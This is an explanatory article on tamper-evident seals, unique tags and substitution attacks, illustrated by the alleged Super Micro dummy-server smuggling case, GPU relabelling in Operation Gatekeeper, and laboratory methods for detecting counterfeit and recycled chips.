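# Unique identification tags and substitution attacks on tamper-evident items

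## Why a seal cannot detect a swapped item

Inspectors use seals and tags to keep track of things they cannot watch all the time, such as cargo containers, nuclear material and, more recently, the chips used to train AI models. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container or joint since the seal went on. A tag is a pattern, number or secret that distinguishes one item from all others, together with whatever attaches it to the item.

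Suppose an inspector shuts a steel box, threads a wire through the hasp, joins the ends in a numbered metal seal and leaves for six months. Meanwhile, the owner replaces the box with an identical one that has an intact seal of the same make and number. The inspector returns, tugs at the wire, looks for scratches and finds none. The inspector correctly concludes that nobody has opened this box, but does not detect that it is a different box from the one sealed six months earlier.

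In a substitution attack, someone replaces an item, or its tag, seal or reader, with a decoy that passes the inspector's check. Tolk's 1992 paper *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, written at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calls the substitution of identical components "one of the easiest ways" to defeat seals and secure containers. An attacker who swaps the whole box does not have to open the original seal without leaving a trace, which its designers spent most of their effort preventing. The attacker needs only a second seal that looks like the original.

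### What a seal shows and what a tag shows

A seal shows that someone has opened a container, but only if somebody inspects it. It does not resist entry as a lock does, though people often confuse the two. Johnston and Garcia drew this distinction in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* after years of attacking seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where their team demonstrated 289 defeats on 198 seal designs. Even a seal that survived all of those attacks would give evidence only about the closure it is fastened to, not about whether that closure belongs to the right box.

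A tag partly answers that question. Johnston and Garcia's everyday example of a tag is the licence plate. A plate identifies a car only while it stays on that car, and it can be removed with a screwdriver. A tag used for security therefore has to reveal any attempt to move it, which is the function of a seal. A seal also needs its own identity, or an attacker can throw it away and fit a duplicate. When the US Department of Energy began developing devices for arms control in the mid-1980s, it required every device to provide both uniqueness and some indication of tampering, according to Jones in *Improving Tag/Seal Technologies*.

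The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follows the same logic in a recent seal made of aluminium and polycarbonate. Its parts have unique patterns etched into their surfaces, and inspectors cut the wire and take the seal back to headquarters for a closer check. If the steel box had carried a seal like that, the owner's duplicate would have failed. To succeed, the owner would have had to move the genuine seal from one box to the other without leaving a trace, which is the kind of interference seals are designed to expose.

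Even a seal with a perfect identity does not show which object went into the box on the first day. The object needs a tag too, and somebody has to record which object is under which seal. According to *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, 2014), a tag in treaty work establishes that an item is one the treaty counts, gives evidence of tampering, and maintains "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken account of the item over time.

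### Why a serial number is a weak tag

NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures* points out that the simplest tag is a serial number or bar code. A manufacturer gives each unit a different number and prints it on a label, engraves it or stores it in memory. This works well for stocktaking, where nobody gains by lying, but poorly against a cheat, because anyone who can read a number can copy it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that basic serial numbers on chips "are not adversarially robust".

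Fetter and Garwin (1990), in *Tags*, calculated how likely inspectors would be to detect duplicate numbers under a planned cap on tanks, artillery and other arms ("treaty-limited items") in Europe. In their example, 20,000 permitted tanks carry painted numbers, with 400 tanks at each of 50 sites. The owner secretly adds 10 per cent more tanks and paints duplicate numbers on them, ensuring that no site holds two alike. Each week, inspectors visit two sites at random and read the numbers on a tenth of the tanks there. They detect the cheating only if both tanks of a matching pair are in the sample. The weekly chance of this is about 1.4 per cent, so after a year the chance of detection is only about one in two.

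If every permitted tank has a tag that nobody can copy, one visit to one site exposes the same violation with a probability of 98 per cent. One illegal tank in the sample is enough to expose it, because that tank has no valid tag. If one tank in eleven at the site is illegal, an inspector who checks 44 of them misses every illegal one with a probability of roughly (10/11)<sup>44</sup>, or 1.5 per cent. Fetter and Garwin describe the effect of tagging as turning a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged items.

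There are broadly two ways to make a tag that is hard to copy. One is to use a pattern that formed at random and is too intricate to reproduce, such as the scatter of reflective flakes in a patch of clear adhesive, or the roughness of a metal surface. Engineers call a pattern they add to the item an applied tag, and a pattern that is already part of the item an intrinsic fingerprint. The other is to put a secret inside the item, in a form that lets an inspector confirm that the item holds the secret without the item revealing it.

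### Keys, signatures and challenges

That sounds like a trick, but it rests on a few standard tools of cryptography.

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a computer calculates from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different hash. For the hash functions in normal use, nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same hash. An inspector who keeps only the hash of a long list can therefore tell later whether anyone has altered the list.

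A public key and a private key are a pair of numbers that a device generates together. The device keeps the private key secret, but anyone may have the public key. If the scheme is sound and the keys are long enough, it is impractical to work out the private key from the public one. The holder of the private key can produce a digital signature, which is a number calculated from the key and a message (usually from the message's hash). Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even a comma has changed.

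An inspector can't tell from a public key alone whether it came from a genuine chip or from a laptop that generated it a minute earlier. The inspector also needs a certificate, which is a statement, signed by someone the inspector already trusts, that a particular public key belongs to a particular device. For chips, the signer is normally the manufacturer. These certificates are reliable only while the manufacturer's own private key stays secret, because a thief who obtained it could issue certificates for devices that never existed.

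Challenge and response puts these pieces together:

1. The inspector's computer picks a long random number, the challenge, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip signs the number with its device identity key, a private key that exists only in that chip, and returns the signature with its certificate.
3. The inspector's computer checks the certificate against the manufacturer's public key, then checks the signature against the public key in the certificate.

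A recording of last month's answer is useless, because it contains last month's number. A signed reply that also describes the device's state, such as the software it is running, is called an attestation. Advanced AI chips already have keys for this purpose. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that inspectors screen chips by serial number and confirm with an attestation from a chip that is switched on.

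The idea predates these chips. Fetter and Garwin outlined an electronic tag that would store a list of secret numbers. At each reading, the tag would release one number and then erase it, and inspectors would compare that number against a master list. The tank's owner could listen to the entire exchange and still learn nothing useful for making a second tag.

A correct response proves only that something holding this private key received the challenge and signed it. The signature alone does not show where the signer is.

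### AI accelerators and why governments want to find them

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia designs. The silicon chip and its memory sit in a package, which the manufacturer solders to a circuit board. In a common server design, eight of these boards plug into a larger board inside a metal case that also holds ordinary processors, and the case slides into a rack.

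This layering complicates identification. "The chip" may mean the silicon, the board or, loosely, the whole server, and each can have its own serial number. A technician can exchange a board during routine maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year, so legitimate swaps happen in any large data centre. A label on the server's case does not identify the silicon inside, and a seal across the lid shows only that the lid has stayed shut.

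Governments care because access to these chips largely determines who can build the most capable AI models. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China since 2022. Its newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, with the stated aim of hindering companies based in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the regulator justified this by the risk that chips would be diverted to buyers who are not allowed to have them.

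Diversion is already common. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* reports one estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The number is rough because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists uncovered. Smuggling is easy because a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends measuring how long chips take to answer signals from trusted servers and following up leads with physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald add that methods like these could later help monitor international agreements on AI.

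All of this depends on being able to identify each chip. A regulator learns very little from knowing that some chip answered from Singapore. The regulator needs to know that the particular chip sold to a Singaporean buyer answered from there, which requires an identity that smugglers can't copy or move to another chip.

### Seven ways identity can fail

Even if nobody can copy a tag, an attacker can still try many other attacks. The main ones are listed below, each with the step that counters it.

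1. Swapping the whole item. The owner removes the genuine item and leaves a decoy with matching labels, as US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro did with non-working replicas. The answer is an on-site inspection that tests a hard-to-copy tag, and tests whether the machine works at all.

2. Copying the tag. The attacker makes a second tag that passes as the first, and one permitted item becomes two. The defence lies in the choice of tag, made with a realistic idea of what the attacker can afford.

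3. Transferring the tag. The attacker moves a genuine tag to another item, as when someone strips the identifier from one chip and fixes it to another. An intrinsic fingerprint leaves nothing to peel off. With an applied tag, protection depends on an attachment that breaks up on removal, and on a record binding each item to its seal.

4. Relaying a challenge. A decoy passes the inspector's challenge to a genuine device somewhere else and returns the answer, which is perfectly valid. Fetter and Garwin saw this danger in 1990 for tags that inspectors read from a distance. Inspectors have to deal with it on site, by controlling the connections to the device in front of them.

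5. Substituting the reader. If the attacker controls the instrument, it can display a match for anything. Jones reports that the Idaho laboratory testing tags for the Department of Energy never specifically assessed the reader, because it assumed the inspector would control it. Inspection procedure has to make that assumption true. Checks between inspections face the same problem with remote equipment, since an attacker who takes over the servers that time a chip's replies can falsify its location.

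6. Swapping before enrollment. Enrollment is the first trusted measurement of an item's identity, and every later check compares against it. If the attacker makes the swap beforehand, the inspector enrols the decoy and it passes for ever after. A better tag is no help. The answer is to enrol early, ideally at the factory, and to guard the item until then.

7. Altering the registry. The registry is the record of enrolled identities and of what has happened to each item since. Someone who can edit it has no need to forge anything physical: changing one entry makes the decoy the genuine article. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of chips as a "single source of truth", which would also make it the most valuable thing to corrupt. Its keepers can sign each entry and publish hashes of the whole, so that a later edit shows up, provided somebody outside their control has kept the old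 hashes to compare.

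## The dummy servers in the Super Micro smuggling case

The best-documented substitution attack on AI hardware comes from *United States v. Liaw, Chang and Sun*, a criminal case that federal prosecutors in New York made public on 19 March 2026. They allege that the defendants sent genuine AI servers to China and staged replicas in Southeast Asia for inspectors. One defendant has pleaded guilty, one denies the charges and one has not appeared in court, so many of the allegations remain unproven.

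The servers came from Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company that builds them around Nvidia's GPUs. Prosecutors did not charge or name the company, but Supermicro confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that all three men were associated with it. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

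### How the servers left

The U.S. Department of Justice's press release announcing the case, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, identified only as Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had an export licence.

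Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. This is the total value of the sales, though it is often quoted as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors specifically trace at least $510 million worth to China, all from late April to mid-May 2025. At a rough price of $300,000 per eight-GPU server, $2.5 billion would buy about 8,000 servers.

Orders on that scale made Company-1 one of Super Micro's 15 largest customers, according to *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (Gerut, 2026). The orders also worried Super Micro's compliance staff, who put holds on shipments and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. They also allege that Chang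 helped Company-1 control the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

### Two inspections, one stock of replicas

The press coverage tends to run two inspections together. Different people carried them out, four months apart, and the evidence about each is different.

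Super Micro conducted the audit of August 2025 itself, because its compliance team wanted to confirm that the servers were where Company-1 claimed to be storing them. Prosecutors allege that by then the real servers were in China and the defendants had set out thousands of "dummy" servers, which the U.S. Department of Justice describes as non-working physical replicas. The department published photographs of some of the dummies in a warehouse that Company-1 had rented. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest*, recounts from the indictment that the organisers provided meals and vans for the crew that did the work.

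The Justice Department states what the replicas were for, but not whether the auditors accepted them. David Rybicki, a white-collar defence lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, took the allegations to mean that the compliance staff had missed an "entire fake company and Potemkin warehouse". Some of the replicas reappeared for the second inspection, which also suggests that the first had not exposed them, since reusing them would otherwise have been reckless.

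It is less clear who was fooled. If a compliance department relies on a "friendly" auditor, that auditor may deceive it regardless of what is in the warehouse. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that during one inspection, an auditor from the company was allegedly off site, enjoying himself at Company-1's expense.

The US Department of Commerce, which administers the export rules, carried out the second inspection in December 2025. It was a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for it by unpacking dummy servers, using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and dummies, and then packing the dummies in Super Micro's own boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing it.

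According to the indictment, as reported in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), Sun also made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit. The officer did not see the real servers, which had already gone. The U.S. Department of Justice doesn't say whether the officer believed the replicas were real, only that the defendants staged them "in an attempt to pass" the inspection. It also doesn't say when investigators obtained the camera footage, so the officer may have arrived with suspicions. Prosecutors don't need to show that the officer was deceived to prove that the defendants conspired to deceive.

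The published accounts do not include either inspector's checklist, but whoever moved the serial numbers onto non-working replicas presumably expected someone to check them and thought the inspectors were unlikely to switch the machines on.

### What one defendant admits and another denies

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. He pleaded under a deal with prosecutors and is due to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. With the plea, Sun admitted his own part in the alleged smuggling conspiracy. Neither Constantin nor AsiaOne reports what he told the court about the replicas, so details such as the hair dryer still rest on the indictment and the footage.

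Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April (*Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, Bloomberg Law, 2026), and Sun's plea does not prove any charge against him. At a hearing on 10 June, Liaw's lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had ordered Super Micro to hand over documents, some of which might help the defence, and the court postponed his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reported the new date that day, and *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) confirmed it in August. Chang has not appeared in court.

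Super Micro says it was a victim. An inquiry led by two of its independent directors ended in August 2026 and found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme.

### Why a sticker was enough

A sticker with a serial number is an applied tag. The conspirators could take these stickers from the packaging of real servers and put them on replicas, which makes this a transfer. They apparently had no need to copy the labels, although easy copying is the usual complaint about such tags. The serial numbers were genuine, because Super Micro had issued them for machines that Company-1 had bought. An inspector who looked them up in Super Micro's sales records would have found every one in order. Holograms or special inks would not have helped either, since they make a label harder to forge but do not keep it on the right object.

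A label that tears when peeled would have made the substitution harder. It would not have been enough if the inspector accepted a label on a cardboard box, because that label identifies only the box. The server inside can leave in a different box, as these servers allegedly did.

Movable labels also let the same dummy represent one server in August and another in December, so a fixed stock of dummies can match the next inspector's list of serial numbers. Prosecutors have not alleged that this is why Sun was changing labels before the Commerce visit, but it would explain why replicas that had already been through one audit needed new labels.

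The more basic failure was to check the labels without testing the machines. A replica with no working electronics won't start when plugged in. If every server in the warehouse was a dummy, trying to start any one of them would have exposed the fraud, even if all the labels looked right. Company-1 had a ready excuse for not offering this test because the servers were in storage. An eight-GPU server can draw around ten kilowatts, far more than an ordinary wall socket supplies, so inspectors have to plan a powered test and usually run it on a sample. But the storage was itself suspicious, because AI servers lose value quickly and a company would need a very good reason to leave so many expensive ones boxed up and unplugged.

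An inspector can also send a cryptographic challenge to a server that starts. According to the indictment, the smuggled servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 GPUs. These hold device identity keys, so an inspector could have required a signed reply from each selected GPU. To pass this check, the conspirators would have needed a relay attack, with electronics inside the replica, a connection to the real server in China and somebody there willing to keep it available. This would be possible but much harder than moving stickers. Regulators could also challenge the real machines directly, wherever they are, which is the idea behind Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act, American legislation on locating exported chips.

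There is a good case for blaming people rather than the tag. Two of the accused worked for the manufacturer whose compliance team was doing the checking, and no tag helps if the auditor is being entertained somewhere else. But by December the government had sent an independent Commerce officer, whom nobody has accused of colluding. The replicas and their labels were the main obstacle to that officer discovering the truth, so even an honest inspector needs something better than a label to inspect.

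Reviewing paperwork is no substitute for inspecting the servers. In 2024 a Super Micro director examined 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone at the company was evading the rules. Gerut points out that the alleged scheme was already running at the time. The false documents in this case named Company-1 as the final user, and a reviewer who read only the documents would have had little reason to doubt that.

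Even a powered test proves only that a server was present on the day of the test. The Next Web cites reports accusing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek of setting up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia, passing audits there and then forwarding the GPUs. If that is accurate, the inspectors saw genuine machines, and only a later check could have caught the move.

### Genuine GPUs under a false name

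In December 2025 the Justice Department announced another smuggling investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Smugglers in that case allegedly put fake labels on real GPUs, whereas the Super Micro defendants allegedly put real labels on dummy servers.

The details of this case are allegations from a Commerce Department agent's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), not court findings. The statement supports a charge against Benlin Yuan, the president of a Virginia IT company with a parent company in Beijing. Buyers posing as ordinary customers allegedly obtained Nvidia GPUs in the United States and sent them to warehouses there, where workers removed or covered the Nvidia labels and applied new ones with the brand name "SANDKYAN". Agents could not connect that name to any real company. The export papers described the goods as "adapters" and similar parts.

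An undercover agent watched two men doing this in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025. They had brought pages of preprinted labels with new barcodes. When the agent asked why the labels had to change, one man said it was for "export purposes". The next day, agents found that someone had covered the anti-tampering tape on the boxes with more tape and added labels with new serial numbers and a false country of origin.

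The false labels were meant to avoid attracting an inspector's attention, unlike a decoy, which has to withstand it. So when a different shipment came through his company, Yuan allegedly told an employee to leave the false labels off because he thought they would look suspicious. The employee removed the Nvidia labels and put nothing in their place. A device identity key would have survived the relabelling, but a customs officer has no reason to power up and challenge what appears to be a box of adapters. To catch this kind of fraud, someone first has to open the box and recognise a GPU.

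The smugglers had the goods inspected rather than relying on labels. Agents detained the goods, which were worth about $30.3 million. The owners' representatives thought the undercover agent had stolen them and agreed to pay $1 million for their return, but insisted on an inspection first. Yuan arranged for six people to go to the warehouse, where they opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory and photographs of the relabelled boards. The money arrived after they finished.

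## Counterfeit, remarked and recycled chips

Dealers were selling chips under false labels long before the alleged case of a warehouse filled with dummy servers. Defence contractors and testing laboratories have spent about twenty years learning to catch these chips, and their experience is the best guide to what an inspector can learn by examining one. Some counterfeit chips are copies, but many were made in the named manufacturer's own factory, and the seller is lying about their age, grade or paperwork.

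### What is genuine in each kind of counterfeit

Guin, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*, sorted counterfeits into seven kinds. Each involves a different false claim.

| Kind | What is genuine | What is false |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | The chip, its maker and often its part number | Its history: a dealer took it off a used board and sells it as new |
| Remarked | The chip and usually its maker | The printed grade, part number or date |
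| Overproduced | The design and the production line | The authority to make it: the factory ran off extra chips outside its contract |
| Out-of-specification or defective | The maker and the design | The claim that it passed the maker's tests |
| Cloned | At best, its function | Its origin: somebody else copied the design |
| Sold with forged papers | Possibly the whole chip | The certificates or revision history that come with it |
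| Tampered | Most of the chip | Its behaviour: somebody altered the circuit, package or built-in software |

The kinds overlap, since a dealer who recycles a chip often remarks it too.

Recycled chips are hard to detect by checking identity, because the chip is genuine and only its claimed history is false. If it holds a device identity key, it will answer a challenge correctly and its certificate will check out, since it is the chip that the manufacturer certified. The key does not show earlier use, such as four years in someone else's server.

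Overproduced chips come off the same line as legitimate ones, so a laboratory may find nothing physically wrong with them. Manufacturers have to prevent overproduction at the factory by controlling how each chip gets its identity.

Recycled and remarked chips together account for more than 80 per cent of counterfeit incidents, according to figures that Guin and colleagues cite. Other kinds are probably undercounted, because a good overproduced chip is harder to notice than a scratched one with old lettering under the new, and may never be recorded as an incident.

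### How common they are

Nobody has a reliable count of counterfeit chips. Guin and colleagues quote an estimate of around 1 per cent of semiconductor sales, but any such figure depends on a guess about how many counterfeits buyers never noticed.

The US Senate Armed Services Committee ran the largest public investigation. Its report, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012), describes how staff asked several large defence contractors and some of their testing companies to list every suspected counterfeit they had found over two years. They reported 1,800 cases covering about a million parts. Staff traced roughly 100 of the cases back through the supply chain. More than 70 per cent led to China, and most of the others led to dealers in Canada and Britain known for reselling Chinese parts.

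These numbers show that the problem was large, but they don't give a rate, because the committee chose which companies to ask and the companies could list only the counterfeits they had caught. IndustryWeek's *Senate Report Reveals Extent of Chinese Counterfeit Parts in Defense Industry* (2012), which summarises the committee's final report, notes that the companies had apparently never reported most of the 1,800 cases to the Department of Defense or the criminal authorities.

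One of the traced cases shows how parts can acquire a false history. Suspect transistors from a Shenzhen dealer passed through four companies in Britain and the United States before a Texas subcontractor bought them. The subcontractor's filters then went into night-vision equipment for a Navy helicopter. The last of the four companies, an electronics recycler, had received the transistors as scrap, mixed with 72 pounds of surplus stock. It sold them as new because they were in what looked like their original packaging.

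For its report *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, set up a fictitious company to try to buy counterfeit parts. Investigators joined two online trading platforms and bought 16 military-grade parts, each time choosing from among the cheapest offers. None of the 16 was legitimate, and all came from vendors in China.

GAO warns against generalising from these purchases, most of which were traps. The result is therefore not a failure rate of 100 per cent, though people often quote it as one. Four orders were for part numbers that did not exist, and five specified a manufacturing date after production had ended, so no honest vendor could have filled those nine. The other seven orders were for real but obsolete or rare parts, and are the fairer test. All seven parts were suspected counterfeits, but seven cheap offers are a tiny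 sample. In response to the traps, 40 vendors offered to supply parts that nobody had ever made.

The latest industry figures come from ERAI, an American company that collects reports of suspect parts. It listed 748 parts in 2025 (Akhoundov, *2025 Annual Report*), down from 1,055 in 2024 (Akhoundov, *2024 Annual Report*). Most of that fall comes from one batch of 248 parts that the US government reported in 2024, and without it the drop is about 7 per cent. ERAI appears to count part numbers, each of which may cover many chips, so its figures are not comparable with the Senate's million.

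Global chip sales grew by about a quarter in 2025 with no matching rise in reports. Akhoundov suggests this is because high-end AI components, which drove roughly a third of that growth, are harder to counterfeit, since they are complex and governments control their sale. That may be right, but ERAI's data can't confirm it or rule it out. Independent distributors and test laboratories made up about 80 per cent of the organisations that reported parts, and a company that buys GPU servers directly from the manufacturer has little reason to involve either.

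### Fake and refurbished GPUs

Documented cases of counterfeit data-centre GPUs are scarce. ERAI lists Super Micro among the brands that first appeared in its reports in 2025, but does not describe the part. *CALCE/SMTA Counterfeit Symposium in its Twentieth Year* (Das, 2026), a presentation for a research centre at the University of Maryland, shows a suspected counterfeit network card beside a good one, which suggests that counterfeiters make whole circuit boards as well as single chips.

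Fake consumer graphics cards are better documented, and they vary greatly in quality. Wccftech's *Scammers Now Selling Fake NVIDIA RTX Graphics Cards With Glued-Down Plastic GPUs* describes cards with a piece of plastic in place of the processor. In a case from Tom's Hardware's *DRAM shortage fuels fake GPU scams*, a card sold as an RTX 4080 contained an RTX 3060 laptop chip, a much weaker processor. The most careful of these fakes was a non-working RTX 4090 that reached a repair shop in 2026. Somebody had laser-etched false markings onto the processor and memory chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the repairer, in a comment on a video about the card, judged it to be factory work, beyond the ability of even a professional workshop.

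The markings on that card matter because many buyers trust what is inside a card. On a modern GPU the silicon usually lies face down, so anyone who removes the cooler sees its back, which is blank except for a few lines of etched text that are no more trustworthy than any other label.

Refurbishing is better documented than faking. Notebookcheck reports that Chinese firms repair hundreds of Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs, even though American export rules bar their sale to China. Years of running at full load wear out the power circuits, memory and fans. A repaired H100 is not a counterfeit unless somebody sells it as new. But it combines a genuine core with parts from other sources, so an inspector may find that it no longer matches a photograph or measurement from the factory.

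### What laboratories look for

Most laboratories follow a common standard, the *AS6171 Test Methods Standard* (2016) from SAE, an American engineering body. It applies once a buyer has decided to use parts that cannot be traced to their manufacturer. The buyer first scores the part's risk to decide how much testing to pay for. According to CALCE (2022), a Maryland research centre, the score combines the risk that the part is counterfeit, the worst effect on the product if the part fails, and the worst effect of the product itself failing. The buyer then adjusts the score for how scarce the part is and whether others have reported problems with it, and the result places the part in a risk tier.

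The GAO purchases show how the main tests perform on real counterfeits. GAO sent 12 of the 16 to a laboratory, leaving out the four with invented part numbers. Each purchase contained several samples and failed a test if the laboratory found a problem in the samples it examined. In the table, the "die" is the piece of silicon inside the package, and the "leads" are the metal legs that connect the package to a board.

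| Test | What the laboratory looks for | Purchases that failed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | Scratches, mismatched surfaces, old lettering under new | 12 of 12 | Careful remarking, and anything inside |
| Solvents | A false top coating or printed marking that comes off | 4 of 6 | Remarking that uses no soluble coating or ink |
| Electron microscope | Traces of sanding or blasting | 10 of 12 | A chip whose surface nobody altered |
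| X-ray fluorescence | The wrong metals in the leads | 6 of 12 | A used chip with its original leads |
| X-ray imaging | A die of the wrong size, missing wires | 3 of 12 | The right die with a false grade or history |
| Opening the package | The wrong maker, part number or version on the die | 9 of 12 | A recycled or overproduced chip, whose die is genuine |

The cheapest method detected all the counterfeits, while X-ray inspection detected a quarter. These results reflect the counterfeiters' poor workmanship as much as the tests, because they had left scuffs, bent leads and misshapen logos. Many other clues came from comparing samples within a purchase. One set of memory chips, supposedly a single batch, contained a competitor's dies with different copyright years, 1986 and 1992. A counterfeiter who started with a uniform batch of used chips would have left far fewer inconsistencies.

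X-ray images and material tests are most informative when the laboratory has a known genuine chip, called a golden part, for comparison. Without one, engineers can only compare the suspect chips with each other or with the data sheet.

Opening a package gives the most direct evidence of what is inside, but the laboratory has to cut off the lid or dissolve the casing with corrosive chemicals. A buyer with a thousand supposedly identical chips can sacrifice a few and draw conclusions about the rest, but an inspector cannot use this method to check whether a particular chip is the one in the registry, because the test would ruin that chip.

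Electrical tests check whether a chip works and whether its voltages, currents and timing match the data sheet. They expose empty packages, wrong dies and chips relabelled for temperatures they can't survive. They are much less effective at detecting recycled chips, which generally work. Of the suspected counterfeits that ERAI recorded in 2025, 24 per cent had passed an electrical test and only 12 per cent had failed one. Akhoundov concludes that electrical testing alone would have missed almost a quarter. If the other 64 per cent had no electrical result on file, the tests missed about two-thirds of the parts tested. That figure is also unreliable, because ERAI does not class a part as counterfeit on an electrical failure alone, which excludes some failures from the count, and the companies that submit reports often leave out passes.

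A recycled chip that passes testing at first may also not last long. Counterfeiters had recycled Xilinx chips that ended up in an ice detector on a Navy aircraft, and Xilinx told the Senate committee that it "may be next to impossible" to predict how much life such devices have left.

Experts can disagree about the same evidence. Guin and colleagues mention a chip that one laboratory declared counterfeit and another declared authentic. I-Connect007 describes a batch with visible defects that investigators could not reject outright, because routine re-coating of the leads after long storage might have caused them. Honest handling also leaves marks, so an inspector who accuses a company or a government because of a scuffed surface should expect the reply that handling caused it.

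Time and cost also limit testing. Electron microscopy alone can take more than eight hours per component. University of Florida's *Counterfeit Detection and Avoidance* (2018), a set of lecture slides, criticises the standards for addressing only recycled and remarked parts. SAE has since been revising AS6171. In April 2026 Das listed a new part of the standard, covering whole assemblies such as GPU boards, as complete but awaiting release with the other updates. Experts at a June conference stressed that buyers need traceable records as well as laboratory tests, according to the University of Maryland's summary, *2026 Counterfeit Parts and Materials Symposium at College Park* (2026).

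### Measuring how long a chip has run

Sellers of recycled chips mainly misrepresent their age, so engineers have looked for ways to measure wear directly. Transistors slow down with use. In a simulation that Guin and colleagues describe, one signal path through a circuit became about 10 per cent slower after a year of use and 17 per cent slower after four. Most of the slowing happens early, which helps detect chips used for only a few months.

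New chips also differ from each other, so a slow chip may be old or may have been slow when it left the factory. One way to tell them apart is to take many measurements and have a computer learn the range found in new chips. Researchers took 49 electrical measurements from each of 313 microprocessors, then aged the same chips under stress and repeated the measurements at four later points. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, using only new chips, half of them. It then separated new chips from aged ones without error.

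The result is striking, but the test conditions favored the method. The "counterfeits" were chips from known production lots that the researchers had aged under controlled conditions, whereas real recycled chips have varied histories of use. The method also needs measurements from chips known to be new, which usually requires the manufacturer's help. Guin and colleagues call the early results encouraging but say more research is needed, and they warn that new and used chips become hard to tell apart when manufacturing variation is large.

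A designer can avoid much of this by building an ageing sensor into the chip. There are two main types:

- A ring oscillator is a small loop of circuitry that switches back and forth at a speed set by its transistors. The sensor has two of them. One wears as the chip runs and the other serves as a reference. The gap between their speeds gives a rough measure of use, and because both sit on the same chip, it matters less whether that chip was fast or slow to begin with.
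- An antifuse sensor counts clock cycles or other activity and keeps writing the total into memory that accepts each entry only once. A dealer who cleans and relabels the chip cannot wind the count back. This type takes up more space, but manufacturing variation does not affect the reading.

Neither helps with chips already in circulation, because the designer has to include the sensor from the start. Neither can detect a clone or an overproduced chip if it is new. In 2014, many of the protective features in the survey had not reached production.

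A trustworthy usage counter on AI chips would also be valuable outside the second-hand market. Suppose an owner declares that a hundred GPUs have been in storage since the last inspection. If their counters have advanced by four thousand hours, the declaration is false, even though every chip's identity is correct.

### A part that sells and a decoy that passes

Commercial counterfeiters start with cheap raw material. The Senate hearing describes workers in Shantou stripping chips from discarded electronics by hand, and others then sanding off the old markings and printing new ones. Counterfeiters do this for profit, and every extra hour of careful work reduces it. The chip also has to work, at least for a while, because most buyers will solder it into a circuit and switch it on.

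A smuggler's decoy has to satisfy an inspector once, not a customer who will use it. If the inspector never turns the machine on, the decoy doesn't need a working circuit. The plastic GPUs were similar, since they only had to look right until the buyer paid. But a smuggler can afford much better work than a counterfeiter, because a $3,000 decoy is still worth buying if it hides the removal of a $300,000 server. The decoy may also work at the next inspection.

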